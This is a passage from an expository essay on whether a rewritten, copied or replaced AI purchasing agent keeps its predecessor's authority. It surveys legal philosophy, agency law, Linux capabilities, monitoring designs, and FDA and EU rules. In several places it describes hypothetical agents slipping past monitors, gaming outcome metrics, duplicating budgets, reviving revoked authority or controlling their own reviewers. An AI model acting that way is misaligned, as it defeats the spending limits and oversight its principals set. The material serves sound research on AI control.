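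The firm can also make sameness a condition by granting the budget to "this version only". The rewritten agent's claim to the budget then depends on whether it is the same version, but only because the firm set that condition. The firm should define "version", since an agent with a new language model and its old memory would pass Zhao and Zhao's test but fail a comparison of the models' weights.

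## How law and legal philosophy explain inherited power

A grant of authority to whichever agent is in service contains a simple rule of succession. Legal philosophers have long studied how such rules transfer power from one ruler or legislature to the next. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave one of the best-known accounts in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

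### Rex I and Rex II

Hart criticizes the theory that law consists of the orders of a sovereign, someone whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody else. He imagines an absolute monarch called Rex, who has reigned so long that nearly everyone does what he orders. The theory requires only that Rex's subjects obey him, even if they have no opinion about whether he has a right to rule.

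Rex then dies, and his son, Rex II, gives an order. If law depends on habits of obedience, the order isn't law yet, because people have had no time to form a habit of obeying him. Until they do, the country has no lawmaker. Most legal systems avoid this gap with a rule of succession. If people accept that the eldest son succeeds, Rex II's first order is law as soon as he gives it, and it remains law even if he dies before anyone obeys it.

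Hart argues that years of habitual obedience to Rex I give Rex II no right to the throne, because a habit cannot give anyone a right. The habit also doesn't make obedience to Rex II likely, he argues, because it is a habit of obeying Rex I only. A rule, however, can cover people who have not yet come to power. While Rex I is alive, his subjects may accept a rule that they should obey the eldest living descendant of a certain ancestor, and Rex I is the person who fits that description at the time.

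People who accept a rule criticize those who break it, and they generally regard the criticism as justified. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and criticize a player who moves it differently. A shared habit doesn't require this attitude. If most of a group go to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody need object when one of them stays at home.

Suppose that for a year the firm's staff approved every order the old purchasing agent proposed. That habit alone gives the rewritten agent no right to the remaining 60 units. But if the firm had already accepted a rule that approved replacements keep the unspent budget, an approved replacement could place a valid order immediately.

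Such a rule may be unwritten, which can make it hard to identify. If a firm has let updated software keep its spending limits for years, that may only be a habit. Better evidence of a rule would be managers criticizing a colleague who cut off an updated agent, and the colleague accepting the criticism. Hart adds that we should assume an accepted rule is still in force unless there is evidence that people have abandoned it. An existing rule can therefore stay in force if the firm says nothing after the rewrite, but the firm's silence can't create a rule.

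### An amendment clause that amends itself

Someone must also be able to change a rule of succession, and it is not obvious where the changed rule gets its authority. The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised this puzzle about constitutions in a 1969 article. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of a 1990 book, sets it out as a short deduction. Suppose a country uses its amendment clause to replace that same clause:

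1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.
3. So the new clause is valid.

The new clause contradicts the first premise because an amendment supported by 70% of the states would be invalid under the old clause and valid under the new one. But a conclusion that follows logically from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them. If a new law is valid only when it follows logically from existing law, the old clause cannot authorize its own replacement.

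Ross solved this by deriving the new clause from an unwritten rule above the constitution. As Suber reports in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, under this rule people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. This means no rule has to amend itself, but the unwritten rule can never change.

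Hart replied that the two clauses apply at different times. People use the original procedure until they replace it, and the new one after that. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, gave a similar answer. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, thinks this reply fails on Ross's own terms. Under Hart's reply, the two conflicting laws are never in force at once, but the statements in the deduction still contradict each other. The new clause would also get its authority from a clause that is no longer in force. John Finnis called this "transtemporal validation", and Ross thought it impossible.

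Suber prefers another of Hart's replies, that making law is not a matter of deduction. Forty-seven US states have used their amendment procedures to change those same procedures, and no court has struck down such a change. Suber argues that the new clause is law because the state's people and officials accept it. He compares this to a contract whose parties rewrite its amendment clause, which they can do because each version gets its authority from their agreement.

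Suber also sees no evidence for Ross's unwritten rule except that it would be convenient. If every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, no country's first constitution could have become law.

Ross's rule would give the purchasing agent's successors a simple claim to its authority. The firm would accept the agent until it named a successor, then accept that successor until it named another, and so on. After five replacements, a program that nobody at the firm had ever seen could spend the budget because another program had named it. Each system would supply the evidence for the next one's authority, and the firm would decide nothing after accepting the first. If the firm took the rule as literally unchangeable, it could not withdraw it.

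The contract comparison suits the firm better. Suppose two managers must approve any replacement, and both sign a new rule requiring only one signature. The change raises no puzzle, because both rules rest on the firm's right to decide how its agents spend its money. The firm is the *root of authority*, the source outside the agent from which the grant derives. If the agent edited the rule so that its own signature was enough, it would change the text without the firm having accepted the new rule.

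### Rules that a machine passes on

When an agent writes new code for itself, something outside the agent usually determines whether the code survives a restart or appears in a copy. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that handles most of this itself. The host computer only runs programs, stores files and sends messages, and the system contains every other mechanism relevant to its claimed properties.

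Xie distinguishes rules of change that stay outside a machine from rules that the machine must pass on. If an outside host builds each new version, the system can still be clearly defined, but the ability to build successors belongs to the host. The machine counts as improving itself only if its designers put the rules for producing a successor inside it, in a form that it can copy, revise and hand down. Xie calls this requirement "rule heredity".

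Dalek handles self-amendment by timing. The machine can replace many of its own components as it runs, but its basic operating rules stay fixed while it builds a successor, and any revisions to them take effect only in the successor. Suber found the timing reply troubling in logic, but it works here because construction happens in steps, and the old rules have to work only until the new machine starts.

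Xie calls a successor "legal" if it is built correctly, even if nobody has given it authority. Each machine carries a written description of its parts, including which parts may change its structure or start new machines. An offspring receives that description, so it normally has the same technical powers as its parent. It does not receive its parent's ledger, the record of what the parent has done.

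This could cause a firm to overspend. Suppose a designer writes the 100-unit budget into the description and records purchases only in the ledger. The parent spends 40 units and builds an offspring exactly as Xie intends. The offspring starts with a limit of 100 and an empty ledger, so the two machines could spend 140 units between them even if the parent stopped at once.

The firm should therefore keep the limit and the spending record outside the machine. Dalek's strict boundary helps somewhat, because Xie requires all changes to the machine's organization to pass through a small interface where people can authorize, audit or revoke them. But a component that contacts the network directly may place an order without leaving an entry in the ledger. Monitoring only the interface could miss that order, so the firm would also need to control the payment itself.

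### Subagents and replacements in agency law

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers, buyers and sales representatives. Its default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, are the closest existing rules to those a purchasing agent needs.

An agent generally may not pass the job to someone else without the principal's permission. The permission can be implied, for example by the custom of a trade. India's Contract Act of 1872, which put much of the English common law of contract into a statute, distinguishes two kinds of appointment:

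- A subagent works under the original agent's control, and the original agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. When the original agent's authority ends, the subagent's authority generally ends too.
- If the principal has given the agent power to name another person to act for the principal, the person named becomes the principal's own agent for that part of the business.

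A price-comparison program that reports to the purchasing agent resembles a subagent. If the firm cancels the purchasing agent's authority, the comparison program should stop too. Zhu and Wang's rule on revoking descendants has much the same effect.

A program that takes over the logins after the old agent shuts down cannot be a subagent in the ordinary sense, because it no longer has an original agent above it. It could have authority only as the firm's own agent, and the firm never gave the old agent power to appoint one. By analogy with the default rules, the replacement would have no right to the 60 units. The developer might argue that the firm gave implied permission, because purchasing programs routinely install their own replacements and the firm knew this when it bought one. However, a custom of installing security updates would not show that firms also expect new planners.

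An agent's authority generally ends when the job is finished, the agreed period runs out, the principal revokes it, the agent resigns or either of them dies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, adds that authority also ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. For instance, an agent told to furnish a shop should stop ordering shelves after learning that the shop has burned down.

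This rule comes closest to covering a rewritten planner. If the firm set its limit after testing the old planner, a reasonable agent might conclude that the firm would want to test the new one before allowing more purchases. But the rule relies on the agent's judgment, which the rewrite may have changed. A new planner that puts too much weight on finishing orders might conclude too quickly that the firm still approves.

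Agency law also protects suppliers. Suppose the firm has led a supplier to believe that orders from a certain login are the firm's own. The supplier cannot see that the planner has changed and ships 30 units of glassware. The firm may have to pay even if the agent had no *actual authority*, which comes from what the firm has communicated to the agent. The agent may still have had *apparent authority*, which comes from the supplier's reasonable belief that the order was the firm's.

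These are analogies, because ordinary agency law governs relations between persons. The *Restatement*'s commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In a real dispute over the glassware, a court would probably ask whether the firm was responsible for what its software did, not whether one program had inherited another's authority.

### Companies that outlast their staff

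The default rules work differently in practice when the agent is a company. If the firm hires a purchasing company, the arrangement normally survives the retirement of every buyer who worked there when the contract began, because the company holds the contract and its staff act for it. Arbel and colleagues point out that a corporation persists as an entity even if all of its parts change.

A client can still make an arrangement depend on particular people. Investment funds often have key-person clauses, which restrict new investments if a named manager leaves. The fund continues, but the clause gives investors a say when the person whose judgment they relied on is gone.

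Arbel and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own it and would be legally required to disclose their ownership, but AIs would run it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs. Only actions that carried the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's.

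The proposal is meant to connect each action to a human owner and to give courts a stable entity to penalize when an AI does harm. Arbel and colleagues expect that AIs in control of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend its resources on something else. That prediction depends on AIs being able to tell which other AIs share their goals. Salib, who co-wrote the proposal, has argued elsewhere that an AI considering a successor may find this difficult.

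If an A-corp owned the 60 units, it would still own them after someone replaced the model that ran it. It would also keep its obligations, such as a promise to answer a supplier by Friday. Copies of the model within one A-corp would share the same property, so copying the model would not create a second budget.

The question of inheritance would then be whether the modified manager keeps the certificate. If the manager rewrites itself and still has the certificate, suppliers can treat its orders as the A-corp's orders, even if the owners never agreed to let the new version manage anything. The owners would need to decide in advance which changes require the manager to give the certificate back. A customer might also want the equivalent of a key-person clause, which would let it withdraw if the A-corp changed the model that placed its orders.

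### People are not copied or edited

Legal rules of succession developed for people, who cannot be copied. A rule that passes the crown to the eldest child works even for twins, because one is born first. Two copies of an agent may have no such order, so both may qualify under a rule written for one heir. Succession law can also divide property among several heirs, but it gives each a share, so it doesn't need a rule to stop each heir from spending the whole estate.

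An employee's judgment may get worse because of illness or resentment, but nobody can replace her decision-making overnight and leave her memories, passwords and manner intact. Employers can usually let her authority continue from day to day because large changes tend to be gradual or visible to colleagues. Letting a software agent's authority continue in the same way requires monitoring, or a term in the grant that suspends that authority after certain changes.

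Death is also a poor analogy for shutdown. A dead agent cannot resume work, so agency law can end his authority permanently without providing for his return. But an operator can restart a stopped program, perhaps from a version that predates the firm's last instructions.

Hart's main argument still applies despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on the ruler being human. A right to succeed comes from a rule that people accept before the successor acts. But the law of human agents and heirs provides no ready-made list of the changes such a rule should cover when the successor is a program.

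### Authority that passes to a system nobody can assess

A firm with a good succession rule may still get a successor that its staff cannot judge. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who hold power and those subject to it have roughly similar mental ability. People who delegate power need to be able to assess how someone uses it, contest decisions and take the power back.

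Central banks show how oversight works when the gap in expertise is moderate. Legislators may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but with help from economists they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that the checks would weaken together if an AI far exceeded its overseers in every relevant respect, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently. The overseers would struggle to tell whether the AI's explanations were sound or whether it deserved a penalty.

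Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. Opaque reasoning is hidden from people who could follow it if they saw it, as when a company keeps a simple scoring formula secret. Incomprehensible reasoning is reasoning people could not follow even with full access. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might remove opacity, but they would not make every line of reasoning simple enough for a person to check.

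Rost mainly considers an AI with a limited role in government and does not examine how power would pass from one system to another, but his argument can be applied to succession. Suppose the old purchasing agent chose the cheapest approved seller, and the staff could check each choice in a minute. Its successor weighs thousands of signs of future shortages and picks a seller that charges 20% more. The staff cannot tell whether it is right, though it may be, so they no longer know when to use their power to cancel its budget.

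People authorize experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient may consent to surgery because the surgeon has a good record, and the patient can find out whether the operation worked. Rost accepts that a record of results may be enough when the difference in ability is moderate. But a much more capable system might influence the measures people use to judge it. If the purchasing agent were judged by how often the lab runs out of supplies, it could improve its score by steering staff toward experiments that need fewer of them.

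Some of the argument applies less strongly to a private firm. Rost draws several of his standards from democratic theory, which holds that governments owe citizens reasons they can understand. A firm that risks its own money on a program it doesn't understand owes nobody a comparable explanation, at least while the program harms no one else. The firm can also enforce a 60-unit limit by counting, however clever the planner is. A grant such as "buy whatever the laboratory needs" is harder to enforce, because the staff have to judge what the laboratory needs to tell whether the agent has stayed within the grant.

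So a principal can knowingly and explicitly let authority pass to a system that its overseers cannot assess. If the principal has said nothing, approval of the old system is poor evidence of consent to the new one, especially if the principal approved the old system partly because staff could check its work. The rule on changed circumstances would favor asking the firm again. Rost suggests limiting AI in government to areas where people can assess the outcomes. This would also be a sensible limit on the authority a successor receives without a new decision.

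Asking people to reauthorize each new system may not be enough if each is only slightly harder to assess than the last. Rost describes how legislatures might see an AI do well in one area and lawfully hand it others, one after another, until little remained for them to decide. A firm could do the same by raising an agent's budget after every good quarter. Each increase would be a valid grant, but by the fifth version the staff might be relying on the agent to tell them whether the quarter had been good.

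## Rules for when one modified agent keeps its permissions

A firm that raises its agent's budget after every good quarter bases each decision on the latest results. It could instead decide at the start the most authority the agent may ever have, and which changes to the agent would leave that authority in place. Engineers have proposed several rules for this, all of which require the firm to grant authority in more precise terms than "this is our purchasing agent".

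### Authority as a set of effects

Programmers give data a type, such as "date" or "whole number", so that a computer can check which operations make sense for it. Authority has a type in a similar sense when the grant lists specific effects on specific resources, with budgets and conditions, unlike a general licence to "handle purchasing".

In the model that Zhang and Zhang propose, a permission has five parts. For the purchasing agent, they might be:

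- a goal: keep the laboratory stocked
- a phase of the task: ordering
- a set of resources: the purchasing card and the accounts of eight approved suppliers
- a set of effect types: request a quote, place a card order
- a budget: 20 orders

An effect is within the permission's scope if the permission lists both the effect's type and the resources it touches. The model's budget counts actions rather than units, so the firm would add its limit of 100 units to prevent one enormous order.

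A program can compare two permissions of this kind. One is smaller than the other if no part of it is broader. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as a permission for 50 units at any approved supplier and a permission for 80 units at just one. Zhang and Zhang treat a move between two permissions that can't be ranked as an expansion, because the agent can then do something it could not do before.

Typed authority also lets a firm decide inheritance one effect at a time. The rewritten agent might keep the right to request quotes but lose the right to place orders.

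### How Linux treats a process that replaces its own program

The Linux operating system already applies a rule like this to ordinary software. It divides an administrator's powers into separate privileges, such as changing who owns a file or setting the system clock. When a running process calls the execve function, Linux replaces its program with a new one. The process keeps its identification number, but Linux recalculates its privileges.

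The manual page *capabilities(7)* gives the formula for the privileges that the new program may use:

P′(permitted) = (P(inheritable) & F(inheritable)) | (F(permitted) & P(bounding)) | P′(ambient)

P is the process before the change, P′ is the process after it, and F is the file containing the new program. & means "in both sets", and | means "in either". The first bracket contains privileges that the process can pass on and the file accepts. The second contains privileges that an administrator has attached to the file itself, up to a limit called the bounding set. The ambient set passes privileges to ordinary programs, and is empty when the file has privileges of its own.

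Suppose a process that can change file owners and create device files starts a new program:

| Privilege | Process can pass it on | File accepts it | File supplies it | In bounding set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change file owners | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
| Create device files | Yes | No | No | Yes | Lost |
| Set the clock | No | No | Yes | Yes | Gained |
| Restart the machine | No | No | Yes | No | Withheld |

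On Linux, the privileges a process has after running a new file depend on the privileges it had before, those attached to the file, and a limit, not on whether it is still "the same" process. If an ordinary user's process runs a file with no privileges attached, it loses all of its own except any in the ambient set. By contrast, an AI agent whose login still works after a rewrite keeps its permissions by default.

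The bounding set doesn't limit every privilege, because it appears only in the second bracket. If an administrator removes "change file owners" from the bounding set but leaves it in the inheritable set, the process in the example keeps that privilege. The administrator has to remove it from both sets.

Linux recalculates a process's privileges only when the process calls execve to start a new program file. If the purchasing agent rewrites its written instructions, or the developer updates a language model that the agent contacts over the network, the process does not call execve, so it keeps its old privileges.

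### Ending the grant after any change

The strictest rule ties an AI agent's permissions to an exact fingerprint of its software. A fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string calculated from a set of files, and in practice any change to the files produces a different one. The firm records the fingerprint when it grants the permissions, and the permissions end when the fingerprint changes.

Under this rule, nobody has to judge which changes matter, and the agent cannot argue that a rewrite was minor. The rewritten purchasing agent would lose its 60 units at once. But an agent that only corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions would also lose its grant, and the firm would soon tire of renewing grants after such small changes.

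Fingerprinting fewer files causes fewer interruptions but misses more changes. If the firm fingerprints only the list of tools, the new planner passes the check because it uses the same order form and card. Even fingerprinting every file on the firm's computers won't detect a change that a model provider makes on its own servers.

### Surviving a list of changes

Zhang and Zhang's own proposal fixes three things when the user makes a grant: the effect ceiling (B), the transition envelope (the changes that the grant survives), and the initial active authority (P₀, the part of B that the agent may use at first).

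A monitor outside the agent's control then enforces two separate limits. The first is a clamp on the agent's active authority at each time t:

P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". If B permits quotes and card orders, and somebody proposes quotes, card orders and bank transfers, the clamp removes the transfers. For a numerical budget, the clamp takes the smaller number, so a proposal of 150 units under a ceiling of 100 becomes 100. Unlike the Linux bounding set, the clamp covers the whole proposal.

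Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can expand only when the evidence meets the grant's conditions. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

The second limit concerns the agent's history of changes. The monitor labels every relevant change, for example as a "new tool" or "model update". If any label assigned since the grant began is not in the envelope, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action (one whose effects the monitor guards).

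Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should look for into six overlapping classes:

| Class | Example for the purchasing agent | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new planner, model or saved rule | Examine the agent again; continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A tool for bank transfers | Recalculate the active authority; cut it back or request a limited new grant |
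| Delegation | A sub-agent that negotiates prices | Give the sub-agent narrower authority, tied to its subtask |
| Task or phase | Moving from quotes to binding orders | Give each phase its own permissions, with an explicit step between them |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's website becomes a standing instruction | Record where the text came from; review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker check on spending | Stop, and require an update from outside the agent |

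The envelope can end a grant even when the agent's effects stay small. Suppose the firm's envelope allows model updates from the current provider but not a change of provider. The operator switches providers, and the agent then tries to buy 5 units of gloves from an approved supplier. The order is far below the 60 units remaining and well inside B, but the monitor suspends the grant because the firm agreed to an agent built on the original provider's model.

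When an unchanged agent moves from collecting quotes to placing orders, a fingerprint check would detect no change, even though the new phase can't be finished without a binding order. Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, the monitor records the change of phase. If the envelope includes that change, the agent may receive the right to place orders, provided that B contains orders and the evidence conditions are met. Otherwise the grant stops.

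The envelope has to stay fixed. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up some authority, a model update that was allowed in March could become a violation in April, and the agent would lose its grant because it had accepted less authority.

### Why change cannot widen the effects

The main theorem in Zhang and Zhang, *non-amplification*, is that every protected effect the agent causes belongs to at least one ceiling that the user issued, no matter how often the agent changes.

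The short version of the proof follows a single action a, taken when the agent is in state S_t:

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Eff is the set of the action's actual effects, Req is the set of effects the monitor identifies in the request, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step assumes that the monitor identifies every actual effect. The second holds because the monitor admits an action only if the active authority covers the request, and the third holds because of the clamp. This version also assumes that any authority passed to sub-agents stays within a user's ceiling.

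A longer version derives that containment instead of assuming it. It needs six conditions:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has admitted.
2. Before each admission, the monitor takes account of all relevant changes, and it never underestimates what the agent could do by combining permitted actions.
3. The monitor admits an action only if all its checks succeed.
4. A sub-agent's authority is no broader than its parent's or its subtask's, and the chain of delegation is finite. A sub-agent working under different terms needs a new grant from the user.
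5. The agent cannot alter the monitor, its store of grants or its log.
6. Each action counts against one grant and must be valid under that grant alone.

The sixth condition stops an agent from combining grants. If one grant lets it contact any supplier and another lets it pay approved suppliers, it cannot use the two together to pay a supplier that nobody approved. For each admitted action, the proof then traces each permission up through its parents to a ceiling that the user set.

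The second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the agent's harness loads a new network connection, but the monitor's record of the agent isn't updated. The agent runs its usual stock report, which the grant permits, but the report now also goes to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly to an outdated record, so it allows the action. Each time the agent runs the report, it makes another unauthorized transmission.

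A monitor cannot calculate exactly what an agent could achieve through its permitted actions, because those actions may include running arbitrary programs. It has to overestimate, so it will sometimes stop harmless work. Permitted changes that are each harmless can also be unsafe in combination. For instance, the envelope might allow both new software packages and edited settings, which together open a route to the network. Zhang and Zhang call this *compositional drift* and regard it as the main unsolved problem in their model.

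The theorem covers effects one at a time and not the flow of information between them. An agent that may read the firm's negotiated discounts and email suppliers could reveal one supplier's discount to another without leaving its scope. The theorem also does not establish that the changed agent is buying sensibly, since an agent that spends all 60 units on unnecessary gloves stays below the ceiling.

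The theorem depends mostly on its conditions, so it is most useful as a checklist for the people who build the monitor. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real systems violate these conditions, or how often their rule would interrupt useful work.

### Authority that the agent earns

Suppose a firm raises its agent's budget after each good quarter, from 100 to 200 and then to 400 units, and relies on the agent's own reports to decide whether a quarter was good. In the model, an agent that can produce good reports can reach 400, so the firm has only as much protection against a dishonest agent as a limit of 400 from the first day would give it. A schedule with no last step sets no limit on the agent's budget.

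The firm can guarantee a lower ceiling on the agent's authority by making a step depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as the finance director's signature or a test that an independent evaluator runs. A good record can still guide how much authority is active below the ceiling, and the ceiling holds even if the record is misleading.

An agent's authority tends to grow under such a scheme, because a test it once passed remains on its record. Zhang and Zhang recommend a decay rule, such as one that removes any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces unused authority, but an agent that earned a permission once can usually earn it again, so the worst case stays the same.

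### Letting authority follow the evidence

Another approach is to recalculate the agent's authority whenever the reasons for trusting it change. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) lets evidence support a claim about the agent only if it is both valid (genuine and still in date) and applicable (about the system and conditions that exist now). The firm's policy then converts the supported claims into permissions, up to a fixed ceiling.

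The firm's test results on last year's orders are still genuine after the rewrite, but they concern the old planner. They no longer support the claim that the agent avoids unvetted sellers, so the agent might be limited to recommending orders instead of placing them. If the new planner passes the same test, the agent can regain its authority to place orders without a new grant.

An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent has not changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that evaluators tested in calm markets. When prices swing violently, the test no longer applies, and the agent may need human approval for each trade.

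Actions already under way when an agent is modified need their own rule. Suppose the old planner queues a 30-unit order at 1:55 a.m., the agent rewrites itself at 2:00, and the payment service reaches the order at 2:05. In Shajari's design, each authorization carries the current *epoch*, a counter that advances whenever the agent's authority changes. If the order carries epoch 41 and the rewrite has moved the counter to 42, the payment service rejects the order, and the agent must request authorization again. If the agent's authority had stayed the same after the rewrite, the counter would still be at 41 and the order would have gone through.

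Shajari's system differs from a transition envelope mainly in how it handles an unexpected change. Zhang and Zhang's monitor suspends the grant until a person acts, while Shajari's system determines which permissions the remaining evidence justifies. Shajari's approach is more flexible, but someone has to keep a current record of which evidence supports each permission. A weak test, such as one that includes only familiar products, would also restore authority too easily.

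Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios for a trading agent and a simulated broker. The tests cover rejected stale orders and authority that falls and recovers, but only in trading.

### Justifying each action afresh

Under the fourth rule, a modified agent has little or no authority to inherit. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), an agent has no standing permission to take high-stakes actions. It proposes an action, and the surrounding system assembles a *justification proof*. This is a structured record, not a mathematical proof, of the proposed action, the relevant facts, the policies that apply, the level of risk and the most that an approval could allow.

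Several independent evaluators examine the same record, and each approves, rejects or abstains. He and Yu want different kinds of evaluator because each kind misses different errors. A program that checks policy may apply the rules correctly to outdated facts, for example, while a person may understand the purpose of a request but miss a badly formed entry. If the evaluators approve under the agreed voting rule, the system issues a temporary credential for that action alone and keeps a permanent record of the whole process.

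For a 30-unit glassware order, the record might include the current stock, the 60 units remaining and the list of approved suppliers. The credential might allow one payment to one supplier within ten minutes. A successor would need no inherited permission, as with Nayebi's agent, which waits for human approval before it acts. Here, though, programs can do much of the evaluating. He and Yu assume that the agent is untrustworthy.

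The rule requires an evaluation for every important action, which takes time and computing power. It also raises the question of inheritance for the evaluators themselves. They have standing authority to approve actions, so if a developer retrains an AI evaluator, the firm has to decide whether the new version may still vote. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the evaluators, and their framework does not cover how an evaluator keeps its own authority after a change.

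A series of actions can also look unreasonable as a whole even when each action looks reasonable. For example, an agent that splits a wasteful purchase into ten small orders might have a good justification for each order. The evaluators therefore need to know the running total and have a limit on it that the agent did not set.

### The four rules and the 60 units

| Rule | What happens after the planner is rewritten | Main strength | Main cost |
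|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint | The grant ends | Simple, and strict about the files it covers | Harmless edits also end the grant; changes of phase go unnoticed |
| List of changes | The grant stops unless the list includes new planners | The firm decides in advance which changes matter | The list may be wrong, and the monitor must detect each change |
| Current evidence | Authority shrinks until tests cover the new planner | Responds to events outside the agent, and can recover | Depends on good tests and up-to-date records |
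| Fresh justification | The next order goes through the usual evaluation | Orders need no inherited permission | Every important action needs evaluators |

A firm can combine these rules. It could fingerprint the payment code, which should rarely change, and use a list of permitted changes for everything else. It could also require a fresh justification for orders above 20 units or orders that nobody can cancel. The agent could then save notes about delivery times without interruption, but a new planner would suspend the grant until the firm had tested the planner.

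The original grant in the purchasing example contained no list of changes, so under Zhang and Zhang's definitions, any change the monitor labels will suspend the grant. That is a sensible default for purchases that nobody can undo, because a needless suspension only delays the firm.

None of this shows that the firm in the example had adopted such a default. If it had no rule, its staff would have to decide about the new planner.

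### Medical devices with planned changes

Regulators already use lists of permitted changes for AI in medicine. In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly. Under Title 21, § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, the maker can skip that step if the change follows a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has already approved.

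According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a change control plan for AI software should have three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which should be few, specific and testable. A maker might list retraining on new data of the same kind, or accepting images from other makes of scanner. The second part sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

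The plan works like a transition envelope. A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, however well the new version performs. The maker generally needs to make another submission before adding to or otherwise changing the plan. The FDA will consider plans for updates that software installs automatically, and suggests setting limits on how far those updates can go.

A listed change must also meet its performance target. Releasing a retrained model that misses the target departs from the plan, which generally makes the device illegal to sell. Zhang and Zhang's envelope has no such requirement, although a firm could add one by defining a permitted change as "a new planner that passes the supplier test".

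Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device was changed under a plan, the statute requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, unless the changed version has since been cleared in its own submission. Without this rule, each maker could start from the last one's changes, and devices could end up very different from anything the agency had examined.

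The permission here belongs to the company that sells the device, not to the software. But the agency faces the same problem as the firm, because patients will encounter a different version from the one the agency approved.

As of late 2026, the FDA's current guidance is the August 2025 version, which keeps the three-part plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an approved plan. The researchers could not identify what was keeping makers from using these plans.

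Devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots for patients, may fit the plans less well. The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device can change through its model, prompts or guardrails, and that the agency thinks this can make its intended use harder to confine. If nobody can say where the intended use ends, it is of limited help as a limit on changes. The comment period ended on October 19, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is a basis for discussion and sets no policy.

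### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") before putting it on the market.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the current user keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn after they are sold, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

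The EU rule is less strict than a transition envelope. Under the EU rule, an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor purpose leaves the original assessment in force, while Zhang and Zhang's monitor would suspend the grant because the change was not on the list. This avoids needless interruptions, but someone has to judge whether an unplanned change affected compliance, and the provider benefits from finding that it did not.

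The rule has had little practical effect because the requirements it protects do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, set new dates for them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2, 2028.

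According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A provider with an old hiring system could therefore avoid the new requirements by leaving its design unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

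## Replacement, copying and rollback with several successors

The rules above apply to one changed agent at a time, so they can fail when an agent has two successors. In Zhu and Wang's case, an agent with 100 units has two successors that can together spend 200. Both successors can stay within the transition envelope, so a monitor that checks them one at a time detects no violation. The original agent also had one execution slot, meaning that only one copy could make payments at any time, and that limit fails as well if both successors inherit the grant.

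Whether total spending can exceed 100 units depends on how many successors are active and how much each may spend. Nobody can learn that by checking one successor, however strictly, so someone has to keep accounts for the whole group.

### Six ways that separate checks fail

Zhu and Wang describe six failures in which every agent looks acceptable on its own. In the purchasing case, with 60 of the firm's 100 units left, they might look like this:

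| Failure | What looks acceptable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated budget | Two copies each have a limit of 60 units | Together they spend 120 |
| Combined permissions | One copy may read negotiated prices, and the other may email suppliers | Together they send one supplier's prices to another |
| Missed descendants | A copy that was offline when the firm canceled the budget returns with a valid-looking permission | It keeps buying |
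| Overlap | The new agent starts, but a crash interrupts the command that stops the old one | Both place orders |
| Revived authority | The firm reinstalls an early version whose files show 100 units left | The 40 units already spent become available again |
| Self-certification | Three reviewers with different names approve a new version | The agent controls all three |

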